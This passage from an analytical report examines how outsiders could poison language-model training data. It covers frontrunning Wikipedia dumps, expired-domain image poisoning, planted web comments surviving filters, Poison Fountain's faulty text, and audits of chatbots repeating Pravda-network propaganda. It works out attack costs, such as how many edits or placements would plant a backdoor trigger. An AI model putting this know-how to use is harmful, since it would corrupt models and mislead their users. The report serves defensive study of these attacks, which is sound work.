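English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, so 6.5% is roughly 450,000 documents. That is 1,800 times 250, so Wikipedia seems to be an easy way for outsiders to poison a dataset.

But poisoning 450,000 articles would mean editing all seven million, so the 6.5% is better understood as a success rate for individual edits. At that rate, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get 250 poisoned articles into a dump, or 780 if as many as 32% of the edits lasted long enough. The attacker would have to make them all during a single dump run, because reverted edits are missing from the next dump. Hundreds of bad edits in a day would probably get the accounts banned before the attacker finished. If the edits added gibberish like Souly and colleagues', Wikipedia's automated tools would probably remove them faster than the average bad edit.

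An attack with 250 edits is therefore much less certain to work than you would expect from the headline figure, but it is still plausible for somebody with many accounts. According to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so poisoning 6.5% of it would affect only about 0.004% of the collection. That small share is no obstacle if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their proportion.

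Shifting a political opinion this way would be harder. Wikipedia might have one article on the Harbour Party's toll bridge and brief mentions in a dozen others. Shifting brand preferences in small models took a quarter of a million tokens, which would be many times the length of all that text combined. Remarks about the bridge would look odd in thousands of articles about football or chemistry. Graf and colleagues planned for a much larger target, public comment sections across the web.

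Frontrunning suits a backdoor better, because a meaningless trigger can go in any article. It could also suit an attacker planting one false fact about an obscure person, because little other text would contradict it. DBpedia, a widely used database of facts from Wikipedia, relies on the same dumps, so a false claim could spread there too.

### What the defences cost

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is a content hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file, even to a single pixel, produces a different code. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash with each image's address, and the download software discards any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack if the maintainer calculated the hashes before the attacker took over the domain.

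Checking images against their original hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original Conceptual Captions 3M, downloaded in 2018, with the images at the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Checking would have rejected the other 1.8 million. Websites often resize or recompress their pictures, which changes the hash just as an attack would. Perceptual hashes stay the same after small changes to an image, and COYO-700M includes them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that has the same perceptual hash as the original.

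The conference's reviewers objected that the attack revealed no new flaw because it worked only where people had left out standard protection. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted the paper. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the mistake is worth measuring because almost everyone still makes it. The loss of 1.8 million images helps explain why.

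Hashes do little to protect a fresh crawl of the web, because pages are supposed to change and nobody has a trusted original to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers could accept only material that appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to control more sites. But a developer who applied this rule strictly would lose anything that only one source reports, including much local news, and a well-funded propagandist can run many websites.

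The defences against frontrunning are easier to apply. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the software will reach a given one. The average bad edit lasts about 2.5 hours, so if a run takes 24 hours, the chance that the software reaches the article during that time is about 10.5%. This is about a third of the 32% of bad edits that last more than an hour. The 32% is a fairer comparison than the 6.5% figure, which was a deliberately low estimate of the attacker's chances.

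The second defence is to wait before releasing the dump and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as many in the dump. The dump would be slightly older and take some extra work to produce. Wikipedia would also have to decide whose corrections to trust, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text. Neither defence works as well against somebody who keeps restoring the edit from new accounts.

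### What maintainers have changed

The team told the maintainers of all ten original datasets about the problem, and six of them, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, now come with hashes. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images, also released hashes to protect future downloads against poisoning.

LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, says it calculated hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of the poisoning study. After researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child abuse images in the dataset, LAION compared these hashes with lists from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them.

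However, publishing hashes protects only the people who check them. Software called *img2dataset* accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains, and the team added a hash-checking option to it. According to the software's PyPI page, the option is still off by default, so the hashes don't protect a researcher who follows the basic instructions. The page recommends the option for users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

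Wikipedia's dumps have changed too, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped making mid-month dumps and began publishing the output of a new system alongside that of the old one, according to *Publish Dumps 2* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker. An attacker now gets one chance a month instead of two. However, the old system will still produce the file most convenient for training a language model, which contains current articles without their discussion pages or past versions. The discussion doesn't mention frontrunning, random order or a delay for corrections.

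The new system might make the attack harder, although its stated aim is reliability. It builds its files from a central database table of page versions, as the foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes, but it is unclear whether this makes copying times less predictable. The new files also come with hashes, according to *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, another entry in the tracker. Users can check these to confirm that a file downloaded intact, but the hashes don't reveal whether an article contained a false sentence when it was copied.

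More relevant protection may come from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's service for companies that reuse its content in bulk. In 2025 it introduced models that score content quality. In April 2026 it added a revert-risk score, which estimates how likely editors are to undo a change, to the information it supplies from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of facts. A developer could use such scores to leave out doubtful edits before editors deal with them. The scores would work best on crude vandalism and worst on plausible but slanted edits that editors tend to leave alone.

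## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering?

Most text planted on other people's websites never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a comment someone tries to plant on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, or about 4% if the page already has a comment section. The filters that keep these figures low remove pages that are repetitive, badly formatted or in the wrong language, but they don't check whether claims are true. Some developers also have another model rewrite web text, which destroys crude sabotage but preserves most planted claims.

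### From web page to training document

First, a crawler saves a copy of the page. Software then extracts the readable text from the page's code and discards menus and other clutter. Simple rules remove blocklisted sites and documents that are too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language filter removes text in unwanted languages. A quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and bad text, scores what remains. Other software removes duplicates.

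*Olmo 3* gives the number of web documents left after each step for Dolma 3, starting from 104 Common Crawl archives that run to the end of 2024:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

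Only about 1.2% of the documents reached the final mix. But removing duplicates doesn't necessarily remove the text, because one copy stays. Among near-copies, the software keeps the one with the latest crawl date. If somebody adds a comment to an old article, the new copy may therefore replace the clean one, though a later crawl may replace it with a clean copy if a moderator has deleted the comment by then.

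Removing duplicates hurts an attacker who publishes the same page repeatedly. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 179 copies of pages from one home-made crawler trap in Common Crawl, containing only 55 different documents. But Olmo 3's developers could repeat the highest-rated pages up to seven times in the final mix, so a comment on one of those pages might appear more than once.

### Following a planted comment

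Graf and colleagues call their analysis HALFLIFE. It breaks the inclusion probability into three parts:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters).

The second and third probabilities apply only to pages that passed the previous step. To estimate the first, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

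The team replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages with short planted questions and answers, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. The extraction software kept 71.9% of these planted comments. The team also posted comments on test sites on its own computers and confirmed that they appeared in the extracted text.

It then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes 5.5%, so the whole calculation is

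0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. That may be because the sample came from a single crawl, whereas many of Olmo 3's duplicates came from repeated visits to the same sites.

These losses have little to do with the planted text, because the filters accept or reject whole pages. Of the pages that kept their original comments, 7.2% passed, compared with 5.5% of those with planted comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly.

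Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of documents that survived filtering. Reaching 0.13% would also require a planted comment on every page with a comment section.

### How many attempts would 250 documents take?

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Almost all of these attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comments, and an attacker could skip such pages. For pages known to have comments, the chance of success is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so about 6,300 placements would be enough. We calculated this second figure from the team's numbers.

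Both figures assume anyone can post wherever there is a comment section. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comments, the team found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If that share holds generally, an attacker who never registered would need about 820,000 random pages instead of 190,000. Even an open form may have a spam filter or a moderator behind it, and a saved copy of the page wouldn't show either one.

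The figures also leave out the wait for the next crawl. Every page in the sample was already in Common Crawl, but a new comment can reach the training data only if a crawler returns before the comment is deleted and the developer uses that crawl. Crawlers do return to many pages, which is one reason two thirds of the documents in Olmo 3's filtered pool were exact copies, but nobody has measured how likely they are to capture a newly posted comment.

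An attacker might do better than average by choosing pages carefully. However, 250 comments contain only about a thirtieth as much text as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and matching that amount would take around 200,000 placements on pages with comments. Nobody knows whether the number of documents or the amount of text matters more here, but Hu and colleagues found no lasting backdoor after planting 250 documents several times longer than these comments.

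### Why advertisements don't work

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an advertising network fills them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Advertisements would otherwise seem a better route than comments, since an advertiser can pay to appear on thousands of other people's pages without asking each owner.

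Some crawlers do run them, so the team loaded 10,000 of the pages again with one that does. Most slots now filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a separate frame whose content browsers hide from the surrounding page. Only 5.6% put text in the page itself. The team checked that text by hand and found topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code, but nothing an advertiser had written.

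This rules out automatically placed advertisements as a practical route, but not sponsored articles, which the team left out because the site's owner controls them. A crawler would save a sponsored article like any other text on the page.

### Filters check the format, not the facts

To test how well planted errors survive filtering, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds crawlers readable text and code with deliberate mistakes. They checked 322 of these by hand and found that 68% contained at least one error, such as an invented fact or faulty logic. They then ran the text through their own reproductions of three public filtering pipelines. The table shows the percentage of documents that survived each one.

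| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poisoned text passed two of the three pipelines more often than raw web pages did, partly because only 28% of the web pages were in English. When the filters removed poisoned text, it was usually because it looked like technical documentation, and never because of its errors. A fourth pipeline, built for code, kept 93.6% of poisoned code and 95.0% of real code. The share of poisoned code with errors fell only from 66.5% before filtering to 65.2% after.

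The researchers also tested poison from three published attacks, pairing each poisoned document with its clean original. Survival rates for the two versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often.

The figures in the table range from 0.1% to 50.8% for the same text, so HALFLIFE's 5.5% is not a reliable estimate for other developers. The choice of extraction software also affects which pages survive. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran the same crawled pages through three extraction programs and then through identical filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one program survived with more than one. They recommend combining the programs' results, which yielded up to 71% more text. If developers do this, more planted pages will probably get through too.

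Churina and colleagues note that existing filters target spam and toxic language, not plausible statements that contradict established facts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested six language models as fact-checkers and found that they did poorly at finding the errors in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human checkers agreed with one another at 0.92.

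Screening a much smaller dataset isn't necessarily easier. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search for 100 natural-looking poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters tested found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half. Political opinions would be harder still to filter out, because a one-sided article about the Harbour Party's toll bridge may contain no errors.

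### Rewriting removes gibberish but keeps claims

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed every filter and added one of four kinds of planted text. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Gibberish survived in 1.2% of the pages, and text meant to teach a model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. A third attack paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The harmful content survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

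A paraphrase keeps a text's meaning but changes its wording, so it removes word-for-word repetition. The rewriting model also tends to drop meaningless triggers, such as random characters, because they look like typing errors. But a claim like "Citroën is more comfortable than Renault" can be put in other words, and a faithful paraphrase should include it.

Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against the gibberish backdoor that needed only 250 documents, provided the developer doesn't also train on the original pages. It is a poor defence against propaganda and might make it more influential. Li, Cao and colleagues found that models give somewhat more weight to newspaper-style text than to social media posts, and rewriting makes an online comment read more like an encyclopedia entry. Nobody has tested whether rewriting a claim gives it more influence.

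Rewriting may also weaken propaganda by changing its format. Only 34.3% of the planted claims survived in question-and-answer form. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, the planted texts still affected brand preferences after fine-tuning only if they had labels marking the question and the answer.

Some developers, however, turn comments into questions and answers. For midtraining, *Olmo 3* used 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from Reddit posts and their comments. The posts came from academic forums, which would be harder for an outsider to fill with propaganda without being noticed. Still, this route brings strangers' comments into a late and influential stage of training, and HALFLIFE doesn't cover this route.

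### What developers disclose

HALFLIFE describes one open pipeline. The leading commercial developers say they filter their data, but their public descriptions are too general to show whether they look for poisoned documents.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which EU law requires, lists Common Crawl and the company's own crawler among its sources. It describes filters for quality, safety, duplicates, personal information and illegal content, but does not mention poisoning. In an earlier document, OpenAI (2025) says it excludes websites known for spam, which would stop some crude attacks. The company's description of GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions only "rigorous filtering" to maintain quality and reduce risks.

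Anthropic's notice on model training says that the company's crawler skips password-protected pages and that preparing the data can include removing repeated passages, but it doesn't mention poisoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a classifier to find and remove harmful information from pretraining data, such as material about chemical and biological weapons. The same approach might work for a known kind of poison, but a political slant is much harder to define than instructions for a weapon.

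The training data summaries required by the EU are vague across the industry. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, had found 39 of them by August 2026. Its report *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no company named the specific websites it crawled, and most that use Common Crawl didn't say which version. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a known poisoned page was in the data. California also has a disclosure law, but PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as similarly general.

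The companies may filter more than they disclose, since publishing the details of a filter helps people evade it. Without those details, the inclusion probability for a commercial model could be far higher or lower than 0.13%.

### Defences before training

Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers prepare data. The simplest is to remove comments or filter them more strictly than the main text. Trafilatura, a widely used extraction program, already handles comments as a distinct part of the page, and *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, excluded them with a single setting. This approach loses useful discussions, and an attacker could still publish on their own site.

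The second suggestion is to give less weight to pages that let strangers post without an account. This would make anonymous comments less useful to an attacker, but it would also penalise many honest blogs and wouldn't stop a government that controls established newspapers. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of Souly's co-authors, argued more broadly to Fortune (2025) that companies should check where data comes from as carefully as manufacturers check their suppliers.

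Zhang, Jiang and colleagues add that developers could watch public forums for sites known to serve poisoned data, as the researchers did, though a propagandist has no reason to announce the attack.

The third suggestion is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag those where new user-written text has appeared. *RefinedGAW* links different versions of the same page to preserve its history, which also makes this check feasible. Dolma 3 keeps only the newest near-copy, which discards some of this evidence. New comments are normal, so a developer would need some other sign of trouble, such as the same claim appearing on hundreds of unrelated sites in one month.

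Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and removing repetitive comments. In Graf and colleagues' larger sample, 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, a publishing system, so making its default settings stricter could protect many sites at once.

Some poisoned text will get through filtering, so Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that developers keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on. If a chatbot later starts praising the toll bridge for no obvious reason, its developer could search that record for the pages that caused it.

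## Has anyone shifted a chatbot's answers this way?

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case of outsiders changing a commercial chatbot's views by planting text in its pretraining data. Outsiders have often changed chatbots' answers through retrieval, in which the chatbot looks up web pages while it answers. News reports tend to confuse the two, especially when they cover the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that publishes millions of articles a year. Audits of how chatbots handle Russian propaganda have found failure rates from 5% to about 70%. The rates differ mainly because the auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures.

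### Telling retrieval from training

Suppose a chatbot falsely says that the Harbour Party's toll bridge has already paid for itself. It may have learned this from planted pages during pretraining, or it may have found one of those pages in a web search while answering. It may also have made the claim up in response to a leading question.

The most direct check is to switch off web search and ask again. If the claim disappears, it probably came from the search results. If it remains, the model may have learned it in training or may be going along with the question. A tester can distinguish between these two by asking similar questions about claims that nobody has published.

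Dates also help distinguish retrieval from training. Developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it, so a chatbot that repeats a claim days after its first publication almost certainly retrieved it. If the chatbot learned the claim in training, it should still repeat it after the original pages are deleted. With search off, the claim should appear only in model versions trained after those pages went up, but developers change so much between versions that this comparison is rarely conclusive.

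A link to a planted page shows that the chatbot retrieved it, but a chatbot can also retrieve a page without linking to it. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organization that studies disinformation, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. GDI therefore had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

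With open models, researchers can also give a pretrained model the opening of an article and see whether it continues the text word for word. If it does, the article or a copy of it was almost certainly in the training data. But a model can memorise an article without its answers shifting towards the article's opinions.

### What the Pravda network publishes

The network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites in dozens of languages, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and publish no original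 reporting.

The network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, according to a commonly cited estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The group extrapolated from an average of 20,273 articles every 48 hours, in a sample that left out some of the most active sites. Hardly anyone reads the articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, while RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had about 14.4 million.

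The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for AI models instead of people, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, had told a meeting there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But low readership is weak evidence of a plan to influence AI models. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

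The evidence of intent is better for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, which is under American, British and EU sanctions. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 internal documents from the agency. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the investigation, the agency planned networks of websites to influence both search engines and chatbots. One project for Germany was to include about 200,000 web pages, with hundreds of edits a month. The agency also planned imitations of Wikipedia, and at least three went online before their hosting provider blocked them. The documents don't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

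### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither.

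Those percentages correspond to 151 answers that repeated a claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to a Pravda article containing one, so at least 95 of the 151 had no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on the Russian media that the network copies, or accepted the premise of the question. NewsGuard had also found a rate of 32% in July 2024, when it tested chatbots on false stories from Dougan's own sites. The 33% may therefore reflect how chatbots handled obscure Russian falsehoods in general more than the influence of the Pravda network.

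Training can't explain some of NewsGuard's examples. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 as evidence that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its audit two weeks later, on 6 March, which was too soon for the article to have entered the chatbot's training data.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their audit in April 2025 and found a far lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, but nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, usually in answers that disputed the claim. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

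All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about details of alleged biological laboratories that only Pravda sites had covered. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem results from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than from deliberate grooming.

Their data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Links show what a chatbot retrieved, so a shortage of them can't rule out an effect from Pravda articles in training. A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either, since somebody can fill one on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues consider this unlikely for the Pravda network because it translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that republishes everything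 will fill many voids even if it doesn't target them.

Other organisations have tested chatbots on Russian propaganda more broadly. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages and counted citations of Russian state-attributed sources (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the think tank Demos of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. GDI built its questions around data voids. The largest audit used software to generate questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine (Greene and Shapiro, 2026, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*).

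| Audit | Chatbots | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 450 | Repeating a false claim, even with a caution | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 300 | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying a claim | About 17% |
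| GDI, October 2026 | 2 | 256 | Repeating a contested or false claim, even with a rebuttal | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 5 | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a propaganda narrative | Under 10% |

The rates differ largely because the studies asked about different subjects. GDI asked only about claims with little or no mainstream coverage, where a chatbot has little else to retrieve. Greene and Shapiro's rate was below 10% even for questions based on propaganda, and lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Most users ask ordinary questions, so Greene and Shapiro's figure is a better guide to what most people see. GDI's is more useful for estimating what happens on subjects that only propagandists cover.

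How answers are scored matters almost as much. If a chatbot attributes a claim to Russia's defence ministry and warns that nobody has confirmed it, GDI still counts the claim as repeated. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, and Claude in 28%. Those are about 34% and 20% of all answers, far below the headline figure of 70%. NewsGuard also counted answers that repeated a claim and added only a caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only those that confirmed the claim.

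The wording of a question affects which sources chatbots cite. In Maristany de las Casas's audit, chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Some of these citations may have been reasonable, because the category includes official statements and the audit did not score whether the answers were true. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network.

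One of NewsGuard's examples shows how these differences combine. When it asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the false premise that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked *whether* Zelensky had banned it, and recorded no Pravda links in the answers (*References to Pravda domains by prompt type*). By then, chatbots could also find a refutation in NewsGuard's own article. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that in an informal test in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot called this claim and the one about the effigy false and linked to fact-checkers.

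Chatbots may also have improved. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia in a joint test by NPR and NewsGuard. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But this test used different claims from NewsGuard's 2025 test, so the two don't measure a trend.

Alyukov and colleagues collected 416 answers, but from only 13 questions, so replacing a few questions could have changed the rate considerably. Greene and Shapiro largely avoided this problem by asking 6,000 questions, but that many meant relying on software to judge the answers.

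### Pravda pages in training data

Audits of finished chatbots mix the effects of retrieval and training. The best evidence about training alone comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab searched Common Crawl for propaganda and then tested what an open model had memorised.

Common Crawl contained only 37 pages from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The low 2024 count is another reason to doubt that training on Pravda pages caused NewsGuard's results, although other sites in the network and the companies' own crawlers may have supplied more pages.

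About 1.2% of the web documents processed for Dolma 3 remained after filtering. If the 40,000 pages survived at the same rate, roughly 480 would reach the training data. That is nearly twice the figure of 250, but that figure applies to a rare trigger, not to opinions about a heavily discussed war.

DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from the Pravda network, because most Pravda articles are newer than the December 2023 knowledge cutoff of the large pretrained model it used, Llama 3.1 405B. DFRLab instead tested older propaganda by giving the model the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023.

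A site's presence in Common Crawl did not guarantee that the model would reproduce its content. The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl had saved pages from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, without their text, because it doesn't run the scripts the text depends on. A Chinese state broadcaster's press release, which needed no scripts, did appear in the model's output.

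So at least one piece of Russian state propaganda almost certainly entered a major model's pretraining data. DFRLab goes further and says that the build-up of Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models, and that only complete retraining can remove such content. It tested neither claim, and experiments by Graf and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can remove much of a planted preference, at least in small models.

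*The Digital Poisoners*, by Brandizzi, gives a larger but less reliable count. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 web domains associated with the network and found nearly two million matches from 2024 alone. But the search also found 879,992 matches from 2020, two years before the network existed. About two thirds of the matching documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known, unrelated newspapers with "Pravda" in their names. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matching documents as hardcore propaganda.

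Brandizzi also found 30 matches per million documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from Nvidia, and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi takes this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda. If many of the matches come from real newspapers, the filters may have rated them highly because they are competent journalism.

The Pravda network's claims can also reach language models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages, nearly half of them on Russian-language pages. A model trained on Wikipedia is trained on whatever editors wrote based on the linked articles, though not on the articles themselves.

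In response, the TildeOpen LLM team excluded the network's sites from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* describes this kind of propaganda filtering as, to the team's knowledge, the first in language-model training. If that is right, developers of earlier models relied on general quality filters.

### A single page can change a retrieved answer

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website declaring himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. He invented a championship to support the claim. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating it as fact, but Claude was not. The OECD recorded the case in its database of AI incidents (*ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated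 Blog*, 2026).

The speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page, so the test doesn't measure how many documents it takes to change a model. Germain also picked a data void, since no other ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists existed. A page declaring the Harbour Party's bridge a triumph would have to compete with news coverage and the Meadow Party's website.

War reporting has similar voids. Russian state media falsely announced that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. When GDI asked Mistral whether Russia had taken the village, it said yes, but over eight attempts its answers ranged from accepting the claim as settled fact to finding no evidence for it. A single screenshot of a chatbot repeating propaganda is therefore poor evidence of what the chatbot usually does.

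Blocking known propaganda sites from retrieval needs no retraining, but it may not stop a chatbot from agreeing with their claims. When GDI blocked 191 sites for Claude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the claim without the block and 13 with it, a difference too small to be meaningful. Other sites may have carried the same claims. ChatGPT, for example, cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German.

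### People who say they are poisoning models

Poison Fountain, which serves deliberately faulty text and code to crawlers, went public in January 2026. Futurism says it aims to cut off AI companies' supply of usable training data. Red Hot Cyber, citing The Register, reports that five people run the project and that some of them work for major American AI companies, but the organiser who spoke to The Register was anonymous. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project's supporters consider poisoning a necessary "weapon" because they doubt that regulation can contain AI.

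Unlike Germain's page, this is an open attempt to reach training data. At least a few documents from its feed have reached Common Crawl, but nobody has shown that they made any model worse.

The 250-document experiment doesn't support the project's plan, though Red Hot Cyber reports that it encouraged the project's supporters. The experiment planted one consistent response to one rare trigger, whereas Poison Fountain spreads many unrelated errors in the hope of making models worse in general. Halder and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of damage depends on the poison's share of the data, and even thousands of documents would be a negligible share of a modern dataset.

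### Why the absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence

To confirm that outsiders had changed a model through pretraining, an investigator would have to show that the planted pages were in its training data and that its answers had shifted even with search switched off. They would also need to rule out other causes, ideally by training a second model without those pages. DFRLab showed only that the RT article was in the training data. Microsoft's Tay isn't an example of this because it learned from live conversations.

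Outsiders can rarely even search a commercial model's training data for poisoned documents, because the developer keeps most of the data secret. The developer could search it but would have to know what to look for, and might not publish the result. Carlini and colleagues looked for poisoned expired domains and found no attack, but their search didn't cover text.

A backdoor would be harder still to notice, because it stays hidden until somebody uses the trigger, and even then a victim may mistake the result for an ordinary error. Outsiders also can't scan a commercial model for backdoors. The lack of known cases is therefore almost no evidence that commercial chatbots are free of them.

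Untriggered shifts are somewhat easier to detect than triggered ones, because propaganda has to be seen to persuade anyone. If the Pravda network had made the leading chatbots strongly pro-Kremlin on Ukraine, whether through training or retrieval, Greene and Shapiro would probably have found it in nearly 90,000 answers. They could still have missed a shift of a few percentage points, or a larger one on a subject that nobody has audited, such as a regional election.

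## What would ideological manipulation cost an outsider?
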